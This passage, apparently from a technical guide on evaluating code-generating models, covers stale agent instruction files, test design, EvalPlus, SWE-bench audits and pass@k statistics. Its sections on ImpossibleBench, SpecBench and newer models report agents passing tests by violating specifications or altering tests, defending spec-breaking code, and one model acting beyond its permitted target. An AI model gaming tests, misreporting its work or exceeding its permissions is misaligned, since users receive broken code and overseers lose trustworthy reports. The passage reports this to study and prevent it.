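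Jaiswal and colleagues also report that more reasoning did not improve the repairs. Most models used up the token limit on reasoning before they wrote any code, so the result is weak evidence about how they would have done with a larger limit.

### Existing code and written rules in coding agents

Two experiments from October 2026 seem to contradict each other, because agents almost always copied the existing code in one and almost always overrode it in the other.

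In *Precedent or Intent?*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked four agents to add a feature to a small web application. The feature could be written in two ways that both passed the tests, such as returning an ID as a number or as text. When there was no similar code to look at, all four agents favoured the same option in each of six such pairs. When the existing code consistently used the other option, they followed the code in 359 of 360 trials. They were following instructions, since the prompt asked them to match existing conventions.

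Which code the agents copied depended on its location. The agents followed the style in files for the same kind of data about 96% of the time when files for a related kind used a different style. When there was only one example of the less common style, moving it to another file could change how often agents adopted that style from never to always.

Zhu and colleagues then asked for a style that appeared nowhere in the project and tried different ways of requesting it. These are the results for two agents and two pairs of options:

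| Guidance in the task | Trials that passed the tests and used the requested style |
|---|---|
| None | 0 of 60 |
| A code example | 38 of 60 |
| A written rule that takes priority over existing code | 59 of 60 |

The written rule both named the style and gave it priority, so the experiment doesn't show how much each part contributed.

In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) built 40 Python projects with outdated instruction files, the project notes that agents load at the start of every session. The notes contradicted the code, for instance by requiring `print` for messages where every module used Python's logging system. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol followed the notes in 90.1% of their choices. Claude pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but still usually followed the notes. GPT-6 Sol rewrote working code to match the notes in 20 of its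 80 runs, and the project's own tests then failed in 17 of those runs.

The two results are compatible. Agents followed existing code over their own habits unless a written rule covered the choice, in which case they followed the rule over the code. Xu and Wu attribute this to the model receiving notes as instructions and code as the output of a file-reading tool. Developers train models to give tool output lower priority than instructions, so that text hidden in a web page can't take control of an agent.

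Xu and Wu also tested a remedy by adding a sentence to the user's instructions that told agents to follow the existing code wherever it disagreed with the documentation, and to report each conflict. The agents then followed the code in 91.4% of choices. This supports the explanation, although a stricter test would check whether the same sentence has less effect in a code comment.

An incorrect written standard can lead coding agents to make worse choices than they would with no standard. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse et al., 2026) describes an experiment by Mohammadi and colleagues in which agents chose the better implementation every time when a written standard agreed with the code, 33% of the time when there was no standard, and never when the standard recommended the worse option.

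Mehtiyev and colleagues ran an experiment using outdated lines from real projects. One line gave a test command for a folder that had moved, and agents ran it in 78 of 80 attempts. In 19 of Claude Sonnet 5.5's 40 attempts, the first check of its repair ran no tests, and the system often reported the empty run as a success. The agents recovered and fixed the bug nearly every time, but none corrected the line for the next session.

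### Has the problem grown with scale?

Chen and colleagues predicted that misalignment of the kind they saw in Codex would probably persist, and might get worse, with more data, parameters and training time. The models that Dinh and colleagues tested are the closest to Codex, and their results on the altered HumanEval problems can support either side:

| Model | Correct beginning | Buggy beginning | Drop | Share of score kept |
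|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen-350M | 43.0% | 0.7% | 42.3 points | 1.6% |
| CodeGen-2B | 54.9% | 3.1% | 51.8 points | 5.6% |
| InCoder-1B | 41.1% | 0.5% | 40.6 points | 1.2% |
| InCoder-6B | 50.6% | 1.0% | 49.6 points | 2.0% |

The gap in points between clean and buggy prompts is wider for the larger model of each family, as in the Codex experiment. The larger models also did slightly better on buggy prompts, but their scores on clean prompts rose more. A larger model therefore falls further short of its own ability when the prompt is buggy, but it may still be the better choice for someone who only wants working code.

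On the swapped-name test, larger models in the GPT-3 family and Meta's OPT family favoured the wrong code more strongly than smaller ones, while size made little difference in the CodeGen family. InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, did worse than GPT-3. Larger models were mostly less affected by misleading comments. Qwen2.5-7B lost about half of its accuracy, while Qwen2.5-72B lost 15%.

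No one appears to have published a repeat of the Codex experiment on current models. A repeat would not cleanly test the prediction, because developers have changed the training as well as the scale. Chen and colleagues suggested training on human feedback as a remedy, and this has since become standard. The evidence supports the prediction that the problem would persist, but not a general rule that larger models are more easily misled. The most striking recent failures come from models obeying bad instructions, which the 2021 experiment did not test.

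### `longest` beside a helper that breaks ties differently

Suppose that someone asks for `longest` in a file that already contains this function:

```python
def shortest(strings: List[str]) -> Optional[str]:
    best = None
    for s in strings:
        if best is None or len(s) <= len(best):
            best = s
    return best
```

Because of the `<=`, a later string replaces an earlier one of the same length, so `shortest` returns the last of several tied strings. A model that copies this loop and turns `<=` into `>=` will write a `longest` that does the same. Suppose there is also an old comment at the top of the file: "Ties go to the last string." The available evidence then points in two directions:

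| Source | `longest(['b', 'a'])` | What it shows about intent |
|---|---|---|
| Docstring of `longest` | `'b'` | A rule written for this function |
| Code of `shortest` | `'a'` | A choice made for another function, perhaps by accident |
| Comment at the top of the file | `'a'` | A rule for the whole file, perhaps out of date |
| Usual solution, `max(strings, key=len)` | `'b'` | Nothing, since it is only a habit |

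The full docstring requires `'b'`, so the copied loop is wrong. If the docstring left out the tie rule and its example, the helper and the comment would be the best evidence of what the person wanted, and the copied loop might be right. In that case, the model should ask how to break ties.

The safest way to settle the conflict is to name it in the request: "If several strings tie, return the first. This takes priority over the comment at the top of the file and over how `shortest` handles ties." A general instruction to follow existing code would be wrong here because it would give the helper priority. That instruction worked for Xu and Wu because the notes were the outdated part in all 40 of their projects.

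The old comment also needs correcting, or it will mislead the agent in the next session. If ties no longer follow one rule across the file, the comment should give the rule for each function. In experiments by Mehtiyev and colleagues, correcting an outdated line worked better than deleting it, and some agents still guessed the old folder after the line was gone. Recording why the two functions differ, if there is a reason, can also help. *Compact Documentation for Coding Agents* (2026) found that a written description helped an agent when it supplied intent that the code did not reveal, and added nothing when it only restated readable code. The `<=` shows that `shortest` returns the last tied string, but not whether its author intended that.

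## Writing tests that capture the goal

Stating that the docstring of `longest` takes priority over an old comment helps only if someone checks which rule the code follows. This is usually done with unit tests, and their expected results have to come from the specification. If someone runs the new function and copies its output into a test, the test only records what the function does, including any bugs.

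### One requirement at a time

One way to derive tests is to take each requirement, think of the wrong functions that someone might plausibly write, and choose an input on which they all behave differently from a correct function. For `longest`, this gives three tests, plus a fourth for a case where two requirements both apply. Python's `assert` raises an error if the condition after it is false.

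```python
assert longest(['c', 'bbb', 'aa']) == 'bbb'
assert longest(['x', 'bb', 'cc', 'aa']) == 'bb'
assert longest([]) is None
assert longest(['']) == ''
```

In the first test, the longest string is in the middle of both the list and the alphabetical order, so code that returns the first, last or shortest string, or either end of an alphabetical sort, gives a different result. In the second, three strings tie for longest and come after a shorter one. The correct answer, `'bb'`, is not the last of the three in the list, and it is neither first nor last of them alphabetically.

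The third test uses `is None` because a looser check, such as `not longest([])`, would also accept an empty string. The fourth test covers the boundary between requirements 1 and 3. The function should return the empty string when it is the list's only item, because the list itself is not empty, but code that treats an empty string as a missing value would return `None`.

Chen and colleagues printed Codex's eight attempts at `longest` with a verdict on each. The tests above give the same verdicts:

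| Attempt | What the code does | Test that catches it |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 5 and 6 | Meets all three requirements | None |
| 2 | Sorts by length and returns the last string | Second |
| 3 | Reads the first string without checking that there is one | Third |
| 4 | Sorts alphabetically and returns the last string | First and second |
| 7 | Computes the greatest length before checking for an empty list | Third |
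| 8 | Checks for a missing list but not for an empty one | Third |

The fourth test catches none of these attempts, but it is worth keeping because another attempt could easily make the mistake it checks for. The docstring's examples would also have caught all five wrong attempts. `['a', 'b', 'c']` catches attempts 2 and 4, the empty list catches the other three, and `['a', 'bb', 'ccc']` catches no additional ones.

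Values at the edge of a rule should have their own tests. Another HumanEval function, `x_or_y(n, x, y)`, should return `x` if `n` is a prime number and `y` otherwise, and its docstring gives examples for 7 and 15. One of Codex's attempts looks for a divisor between 2 and `n - 2` and returns `x` if it finds none. This is correct for every number from 2 upwards, including both examples, but wrong for 1, which has no such divisor and isn't prime.

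Working out expected results by hand becomes tedious for long inputs. The alternative is to check conditions that any correct result must meet. If `longest` returns *r* for a list that isn't empty, then:

1. *r* is in the list.
2. No string in the list is longer than *r*.
3. Every string before the first appearance of *r* is shorter than *r*.

Only one value meets all three conditions, so a short program can check `longest` on thousands of random lists without stored answers. The random strings should be short, because long strings of random length rarely tie and would leave the second condition almost untested. These tests still cover only a sample of the allowed inputs, while a machine-checked proof would cover all of them.

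### How EvalPlus strengthened weak tests

*Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of tests that are too weak. A HumanEval function should return the common elements of two lists in sorted order. ChatGPT's code sorted the common elements, then converted them to a set, a Python collection that doesn't keep its items in order. The elements happened to come out sorted anyway on the benchmark's inputs, but not when both lists were `[6, 8, 1]`.

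Liu and colleagues built a system called EvalPlus to find such inputs automatically. It needs a reference solution and works in four steps:

1. **Seed inputs.** ChatGPT receives the reference solution, a few existing test inputs and a request for difficult new ones. Three different prompts produce about 30 seeds per problem.
2. **Mutation.** A program makes small changes to the seeds according to their type. It adds or subtracts 1 from a number, removes or repeats an item in a list, or cuts a piece out of a string. For `longest`, cutting one letter from the seed `['a', 'bb']` gives `['a', 'b']`, which tests the tie rule. Each valid new input joins the pool and can change again.
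3. **Filtering.** The system discards inputs that the function doesn't have to handle. The researchers wrote these limits by hand for 83 of the 164 problems, as conditions such as `n > 0`.
4. **Comparison.** The system runs the reference solution and the model's code on every remaining input. If the results ever differ, the model's code fails.

Mutation is needed because a language model is too slow and expensive to write hundreds of inputs per problem. The seeds are needed too, because random changes alone would seldom produce an input with a special structure, such as a palindrome.

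The enlarged benchmark, HumanEval+, has an average of 764 tests per problem, up from 9.6 by the researchers' count. These are some of the results with one solution per problem:

| Model | HumanEval | HumanEval+ |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88.4% | 76.2% |
| WizardCoder-CodeLlama 34B | 73.2% | 64.6% |
| ChatGPT | 73.2% | 63.4% |
| Phind-CodeLlama 34B | 71.3% | 67.1% |

Liu and colleagues report that, across 26 models, pass@1 fell by up to 19.3% and pass@100 by up to 28.9%. These percentages are relative to each model's original score, so GPT-4's drop of 12.2 percentage points counts as 13.8%.

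The drop in pass@100 depended heavily on the model. ChatGPT's score fell only from 94.0% to 91.1%, but the score of StableLM, a much weaker model, fell by a quarter, from 15.8% to 11.9%. A strong model usually produces at least one correct solution among a hundred, while a weak model's only passing solution may be a wrong one that the original tests didn't catch.

The stronger tests also put both open models in the table ahead of ChatGPT. WizardCoder leads by only two problems, which means little, but Phind leads by six. HumanEval+ has since become easy too, as Claude Sonnet 4.5's results in Richter and Papadakis's experiments show.

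Comparing generated code with a reference solution is reliable only if the reference is correct. Liu and colleagues rewrote all of HumanEval's reference solutions and found defects in 18 of the originals (11%). Ten had faulty logic, five mishandled an edge case and three were too slow. One with faulty logic was a date checker that rejected 31 December 1999 because a missing pair of brackets made a rule meant for 30-day months apply to every month. None of the original tests had exposed the error.

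### Testing requirements together

More inputs won't help if every test exercises only one feature. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large programs to build, from a reader for a common data format (about 1,500 lines in the reference version) to an operating system kernel (about 110,000). The agents could see and run tests of individual features, and hidden tests then combined those features. For a database, the visible tests checked joining, grouping and filtering separately, while a hidden test might do all three in one query. The specification required such combinations, and the reference version passed both sets of tests.

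The agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but their scores on the hidden tests varied widely. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, scored 43 to 48 points lower on the hidden tests than on the visible ones, depending on how the researchers organized its repeated attempts. The largest gap in any run was 21 points for programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points for programs over 25,000 lines, meaning an agent passed every visible test and no hidden ones.

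Zhao and colleagues call this gap a measure of reward hacking, which means earning a high score without achieving the goal behind it. That description is too strong for many of the failures. A query that uses three features works only if all three are right and fit together, so unintentional mistakes would also produce a gap. The researchers found some deliberate exploits, but also features that worked separately and failed to share data. Program size accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the gap.

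Whatever the cause, a user who relied on the visible tests would have received a broken program. A small function can also pass its visible tests and still be wrong. `['x', 'bb', 'cc', 'aa']` tests the tie rule better than `['b', 'a']` because the function has to ignore a shorter string and break a tie in the same call.

### Tests that reject correct code

The best-documented cases of over-strict tests come from SWE-bench, a benchmark released in 2023. Each task is a problem reported in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the report and the project's code, but not the tests, which come from the change that fixed the problem. Some of these tests fail before the fix and pass after it, and the rest check that nothing else has broken.

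The developers wrote those tests to check their own fix, which they had often discussed at length. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes a case where a user reported that a function ignored one of its options and asked whether this was intended. The hidden test required a deprecation warning with the exact wording the developers had chosen in a later discussion, which a model would have had almost no chance of guessing.

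To remove such tasks, OpenAI hired 93 software developers to review 1,699 of them. Three developers rated each task from 0 to 3 for how vague the report was and for how likely the tests were to reject valid solutions. A single rating of 2 or 3 was enough to remove a task. The developers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague reports and 61.1% for unfair tests. Overall, 68.3% failed the review.

This rule was deliberately strict. If each reviewer wrongly flagged a sound task 10% of the time, three independent reviewers would remove 27% of sound tasks, so the 61.1% is probably an overestimate. The 500 tasks that OpenAI kept became SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on Verified. Verified contained more easy tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, which is what we would expect if the review had removed impossible tasks.

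Eighteen months later, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they flagged. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks:

| Fault | Share of the 138 tasks | Example |
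|---|---|---|
| Tests enforce one way of writing the code | 35.5% | The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the report never mentions |
| Tests check behaviour that the task doesn't describe | 18.8% | The original change fixed three problems, and the task describes one |
| Other faults | 5.1% | |

The 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI chose because a strong model had trouble with them. It amounts to 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, or 16.4%. If those 82 were impossible and all the others were fair, a perfect programmer would score 83.6%. The best model at the time scored 80.9%, which left hardly any room to measure progress.

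GPT-5.2 nevertheless solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required an `edit_only` parameter that the report did not ask for, and the model's reasoning shows that it had memorized the parameter from the project's later history. OpenAI also got GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to reproduce parts of the original fixes or task descriptions from memory. Overly strict tests give an advantage to models that have seen the answer. The research group Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

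After recommending that developers switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, OpenAI audited that one too. Leading scores on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. Coding agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 of those broken. Five engineers per task, working separately from the agents, judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is faulty and has withdrawn its recommendation.

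This audit found weak tests as well as strict ones. The engineers considered weak tests the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, while the agents did so in only 4.1%. Strict tests lower a model's score and weak tests raise it, so the total can look plausible even when a benchmark has both faults.

### Auditing a test suite

Anyone can audit a small test suite by running it on solutions whose correctness they already know:

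1. Run the tests on a reference solution. If it fails, either the solution or a test is wrong.
2. Run them on other correct solutions, written in different ways. If one fails, a test is too strict or the specification is unclear.
3. Run them on wrong solutions, each of which breaks one requirement. If one passes, the tests are too weak.

Codex's attempts at `longest` are enough for a small audit. Suppose someone adds a test that `longest(None)` returns `None`. Attempts 1, 5 and 6 are all correct, but attempt 5 crashes on this test while the other two pass. The test is too strict, because the signature specifies a list and `None` isn't an allowed input. Attempt 8 passes the test even though it is wrong. An audit with only attempt 1 would have missed the problem. Li and colleagues took the same precaution in SWE-Clar by building a second correct version of every task.

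Small, deliberate edits to a correct solution, such as changing `>` to `>=`, can produce wrong solutions for checking tests. This is called mutation testing, and it changes the code, whereas EvalPlus's second step changes the inputs. Some edits don't affect the results, so they can't expose a weak test. For example, if a loop starts with the first string as the best so far, it makes no difference whether the loop compares that string with itself or skips it.

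Wrong code that models have actually written seems to be even more useful. Liu and colleagues tried to shrink HumanEval+ while keeping its power to catch errors. They compared three ways of choosing which tests to keep, and then combined them. In this table, a lower score for GPT-4 means that the tests caught more of its mistakes:

| What the chosen tests had to preserve | Tests per problem | GPT-4's score |
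|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original HumanEval) | 9.6 | 88.4% |
| Running every branch of the reference solution that the full set runs | 11.3 | 86.0% |
| Catching the same small edits to the reference solution | 11.4 | 82.9% |
| Catching the same wrong solutions by other models | 13.8 | 78.7% |
| All three | 16.1 | 78.0% |
| Everything (HumanEval+) | 764 | 76.2% |

GPT-4's score drops 12.2 points when the original tests are replaced with the full set of 764 per problem. A smaller set of about 14 tests per problem, chosen for the wrong solutions they caught, accounts for 9.7 of those points. None of those wrong solutions came from GPT-4, so it must have made many of the same mistakes as the other models. Failed attempts are therefore worth saving and running against any later version of the tests.

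Tests chosen to cover each branch did worst, because running a line of code doesn't show whether its result is right. Codex's attempt 2 passes on both the empty list and `['a', 'bb', 'ccc']`, which together run every line of it.

### When passing means breaking the specification

The audits above look for faulty tests. A coding agent that encounters one during a task must choose between the test and the specification. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured which one agents choose by deliberately making the two conflict.

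ImpossibleBench took hard problems from LiveCodeBench and tasks from SWE-bench Verified, and used Claude Sonnet 4 to alter the tests in two ways. The "one-off" version changes the expected result of a single test. In one problem, the specification implies that the answer for a certain input is 2, but the altered test expects 3. The "conflicting" version keeps the correct test and adds a second one that expects a different result for the same input.

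The researchers told the agents to follow the specification and not to change the tests, so any pass meant that an agent had broken its instructions. For the SWE-bench tasks, they confirmed that the original fix and the untouched code both failed the altered tests. They discarded 8.8% of the one-off versions and 3.4% of the conflicting ones because either the original fix or the untouched code passed. They also dropped tasks whose original fix did not work in their setup, which left 349 SWE-bench tasks. They had no standard solutions for the 103 LiveCodeBench problems, so they could not check those in the same way.

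GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones. o3 passed 49% of the conflicting tasks, and Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50%. Pass rates were much lower on LiveCodeBench, where GPT-5 passed 2.9% of the one-off problems.

A charitable reading of the one-off results is that the agent may have taken the altered test as a more recent statement of what the project's owners want. In one case, Opus 4.1 defended code that contradicted the task by saying it kept the program compatible with older settings. This explanation is less plausible for the conflicting tests, because no ordinary function can return two different results for the same input.

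Several changes lowered the rates. These are GPT-5's results on the conflicting tasks:

| Change | Tasks | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling the agent to stop and explain any faulty test | LiveCodeBench | 92% | 1% |
| Giving similar strict instructions | SWE-bench | 66% | 54% |
| Letting the agent flag the task for a person and end the run | SWE-bench | 54% | 9% |
| Hiding the tests | SWE-bench | 54% | Near zero |

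The effects varied between models. The strictest instructions lowered o3's rate from over 85% to 33% on LiveCodeBench, and the option to flag a task lowered it from 49% to 12% on SWE-bench. Neither changed Opus 4.1's rate much on SWE-bench.

Hiding the tests prevented the most violations but also lowered scores on ordinary tasks, since agents use test results to find honest mistakes. Letting agents read the tests but not edit them restored those scores and stopped one kind of violation, though not others. Letting agents resubmit after a failure raised the average success rate across all models from 80% to 83% on ordinary SWE-bench tasks. It also raised the rate from 33% to 38% on tasks whose tests conflict with the specification, where passing requires a violation.

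Using another language model to check the agents' work afterwards caught only some of the violations. Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 caught 86% to 89% of them on LiveCodeBench, but only 42% to 65% on SWE-bench, where the changes span several files.

### Rates in newer models

Newer models still do this, at rates that depend heavily on the test. *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of Anthropic's evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, gives the following rates on impossible coding problems:

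| Model | Ordinary prompt | Prompt that discourages exploiting the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% |

The newer model did better, and the instruction helped it more. All four rates are multiples of 2.5%, so the number of attempts may have been small.

Models cheat far less often when a task can be completed honestly. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), which tests agents that use tools, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on 88.5% of tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 86.2%, both with no exploits. The highest exploit rate was 13.9%, for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model trained almost entirely by reinforcement learning. The rates of 40% or more on impossible tasks are therefore a poor estimate of how often an agent will cheat on an ordinary request, though they are more relevant to a user whose tests contain a mistake.

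Progress has not been steady across models. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that METR found a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other publicly available model it had tested. METR could not settle on a time horizon for the model because the estimate was either 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted the runs with cheating.

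OpenAI reports that when a task was difficult or impossible, GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards went beyond the target it had permission to work on in 48% of cases, while the next major model, GPT-6 Astra, never did. This evaluation measured whether models stay within their permissions, so an agent could pass it and still write code that only satisfies a faulty test.

### Why training on test results can reward the wrong code

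Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to produce solutions that earn a reward. If the reward is 1 for passing the tests and 0 for failing, a wrong solution that passes earns the same reward as a correct one.

Suppose 10% of a model's solutions to a certain kind of problem are correct, 5% are wrong but pass the tests, and 85% fail. If training removes the failures and leaves the ratio between the other two unchanged, every solution passes, but a third are wrong. On a harder problem, where 1% are correct and 5% are wrong but passing at the start, five-sixths end up wrong. Real training won't keep the ratio fixed, but the reward is the same for correct solutions and wrong ones that pass.

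Weak tests let more wrong solutions pass. Tests that are too strict reject correct solutions, and if a test contradicts the specification, as in ImpossibleBench, only solutions that violate the specification can pass.

The same pressure exists without training when an agent revises its code until the tests pass. In SpecBench, giving agents more rounds of revision did not reliably close the gap between results on visible and hidden tests, and the worst gaps often grew. Stronger models had smaller gaps, but even the strongest had one.

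The remedy in both cases is to judge the code by tests that weren't used to produce it. For `longest`, the agent could see the three examples in the docstring and run them freely, while the user would withhold the four tests derived above and the check on random lists. These hidden tests must not require anything the specification leaves out, or they will reject correct code, as SWE-bench's did. If the agent sees a hidden test that its code failed, it will start working to pass that test, so the user needs a new one for the next check.

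The request should also tell the agent to stop if a test conflicts with the docstring, and to report the conflict without changing either one. The user can then decide which one is wrong and correct it before the agent continues.

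## Scoring repeated attempts and comparing models

A model can write a different function each time it receives the same prompt, so even with good tests, a single attempt is weak evidence about the model or the prompt. Codex, for example, wrote three correct versions of `longest` and five wrong ones. There are several ways to turn counts like these into a score, and each measures something different.

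### Why researchers stopped grading by similarity

Some older methods graded code by its resemblance to a reference solution. The strictest, exact match, requires the two texts to be identical. BLEU, a score borrowed from machine translation, measures how many short sequences of words and symbols the two texts share.

Suppose the reference for `longest` is Codex's attempt 6, which is correct:

```python
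if not strings:
    return None
return max(strings, key=len)
```

Attempt 2 wrongly returns the last of several tied strings. It begins with the same two lines as the reference and also contains `(strings, key=len)`, so the two share seven sequences of four words or symbols. Attempt 5 is correct but shares no such sequence, because it works through lists of lengths and positions. BLEU would therefore give the wrong function a higher score, which Chen and colleagues found often happened on HumanEval.

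CodeBLEU, a later variant, also compares the structure of the code and how data passes between variables. The 2024 survey of evaluation methods by Chen and colleagues (a different group) reports that CodeBLEU agrees with programmers' ratings better than BLEU does. But it still measures resemblance, and changing `>` to `>=` in a loop can change which tied string the function returns while leaving the structure almost intact.

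### Estimating pass@k

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts passes all the tests. Measuring it with only *k* attempts per problem makes the result depend heavily on luck. For Codex, Chen and colleagues generated 200 attempts per problem and used all of them to estimate pass@k for values of *k* up to 100.

Suppose a model makes *n* attempts and *c* of them pass. Now draw *k* of the *n* attempts at random, without drawing any attempt twice. There are C(*n*, *k*) possible groups, where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*. Of these groups, C(*n* − *c*, *k*) contain only failures. The share of groups with at least one success is therefore

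pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

For `longest`, *n* is 8 and *c* is 3. Pass@1 is 3/8, or 0.375. There are 28 possible pairs of attempts, and both attempts are wrong in 10 of them, so pass@2 is 1 − 10/28 = 0.643. Of the 56 possible groups of five, only one contains all five wrong attempts, so pass@5 is 1 − 1/56 = 0.982. A benchmark's score is the average over its problems.

In Python, the calculation takes one line:

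```python
from math import comb

def pass_at_k(n, c, k):
    return 1 - comb(n - c, k) / comb(n, k)
```

For `longest`, computing 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup> from the observed success rate *p* gives 0.609 for pass@2 and 0.905 for pass@5, both too low. The formula treats each attempt as if it were put back after being drawn. A group of five can then contain the same wrong attempt several times, whereas five new attempts would each have their own chance of success.

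The shortcut is biased, meaning that its average over many repetitions of the experiment differs from the true value. Take a model that succeeds half the time, so that its true pass@2 is 0.75, and suppose that a researcher makes only two attempts:

| Attempts that pass | How often this happens | Shortcut | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.75 | 1 |
| 2 | 25% | 1 | 1 |
| Average | | 0.625 | 0.75 |

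The formula is right on average because any *k* attempts, chosen without looking at their results, are *k* independent attempts. If the true success rate is *p*, they all fail with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>, and averaging over every possible group doesn't change that expected value. The shortcut applies a curved function to an estimate of *p*, so an underestimate lowers the result more than an equal overestimate raises it, and the errors don't cancel. Chen and colleagues found that some bias remained even when *n* was more than five times *k*. The bias shrinks as *n* grows, so a model can look better merely because someone sampled it more often.

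An unbiased estimate can still be imprecise. With 3 successes in 8 attempts, a 95% confidence interval for Codex's true success rate on `longest` runs from about 9% to 76%.

The attempts also have to be independent. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) criticizes evaluations that put the number of test cases into the formula in place of the number of attempts. A function that passes three of its eight tests is wrong, but this substitution gives it a pass@5 of 0.982. An agent's successive revisions aren't independent attempts either, because the agent has seen the earlier failures, so the whole run should count as one attempt.

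### When every attempt has to pass

Pass@k reflects what a user gets only if someone can pick out a correct solution when there is one. A user with good tests can do that, but a user without tests needs the one answer they receive to be right. Chen and colleagues tested Codex-S, a version of Codex with extra training on correct standalone functions. It solved 37.7% of HumanEval problems with one attempt each. With a hundred attempts per problem, at least one was correct for 77.5% of problems. When the researchers instead picked the attempt with the highest average token log-probability, without using the tests, it was correct for only 44.5% of problems.

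A model that gets a function right in 5% of its attempts has a pass@100 of 99.4% on it. A high pass@100 shows that the model can produce a correct solution, but not that it follows instructions reliably.

A stricter measure, usually written pass^k, is the chance that all *k* attempts pass. The same argument about drawing without replacement gives

pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

These are the results for `longest`:

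| *k* | At least one passes (pass@k) | All pass (pass^k) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| 2 | 0.643 | 0.107 |
| 3 | 0.821 | 0.018 |
| 5 | 0.982 | 0 |

The last value is zero because Codex produced only three correct attempts, so no group of five could be all correct. Five new attempts could still all pass, though this is unlikely. Some papers, such as *Is there a future for models in the LLM era?* (2026), use the shortcut (*c*/*n*)<sup>*k*</sup> instead. The shortcut gives 0.141 for *k* = 2 and is too high on average, which makes a model look more reliable than it is.

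Current models also show a large gap between the two measures on difficult functions. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026) tested models on 17 tasks in finite element analysis, a method for calculating how structures bend or vibrate by dividing them into small pieces. Each task gave a signature and a detailed docstring, and each model attempted it five times. When Claude Opus 5 had to answer without running code, its pass@3 was 90.6% and its pass^3 was 65.9%. When it could run and revise its code in a simple agent program, the figures rose to 96.5% and 77.1%. Even then, the model would fail at least one of three attempts on almost a quarter of the tasks, on average.

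The highest scores in the study, 97.6% and 88.8%, came from a setup in which one agent wrote the code and another tested it without seeing the source. This setup used Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, so the improvement over Opus 5 may be partly due to the models.

### Temperature

Temperature is a setting that controls how often the software picks lower-scoring tokens. The software divides every token's score by the temperature before converting the scores to probabilities. If two tokens have probabilities of 80% and 20% at a temperature of 1, the more likely token's probability rises to 99.9% at a temperature of 0.2 and falls to 67% at a temperature of 2.

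A higher temperature produces more varied attempts. This helps pass@k when *k* is large, since only one attempt has to succeed, but it can make a single attempt worse. For a Codex model with 679 million parameters, Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. A model's published pass@1 and pass@100 may therefore come from different temperatures, in which case a user can't get both scores with one setting.

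Lowering the temperature makes a model's output more consistent, but not necessarily more correct. If the model's most likely version of `longest` returns the last of the tied strings, it will make that mistake nearly every time at a low temperature.

### Comparing two models or two prompts

Small differences between models' benchmark scores are often due to chance. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) distinguishes two sources of this noise. Prediction noise comes from a model giving different answers to the same problem, while data noise comes from the selection of problems, since another selection might have favored a different model. More attempts per problem reduce only the prediction noise.

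On HumanEval's 164 problems, a model that solves half has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 164), or about 4 percentage points. Comparing two such models as if they had taken separate tests multiplies this by √2, and a difference then has to reach about 11 points to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Wang shows how to do better:

| Method | Smallest significant difference on HumanEval |
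|---|---|
| Separate scores, one attempt per problem | 11 points |
| Separate scores, averaged over many attempts | 8 points |
| Differences on each problem, one attempt | 8 points |
| Differences on each problem, averaged over many attempts | 2 to 4 points |

Comparing the models problem by problem reduces noise because they tend to fail on the same problems, and that shared difficulty cancels out. Lowering the temperature does not replace running more attempts. On CRUXEval, which tests predictions of what code does, a temperature of 0.2 gave less prediction noise than 0.8 but more data noise, and the total stayed about the same.

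A fair comparison of two models or two prompts has four steps:

1. Give both the same problems, tests and settings.
2. Make several attempts at each problem and record the share that pass.
3. Subtract one share from the other on each problem. The average of these differences is the result, and its standard error is their standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of problems. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side.
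4. Count how many problems improved and how many got worse.

The last step can change the conclusion. Suppose that two new prompts each solve ten more HumanEval problems than an old one, with one attempt per problem:

| | Fail to pass | Pass to fail | Difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 15 | 5 | 6.1 points | 0.8 to 11.4 |
| Prompt B | 40 | 30 | 6.1 points | −3.9 to 16.1 |

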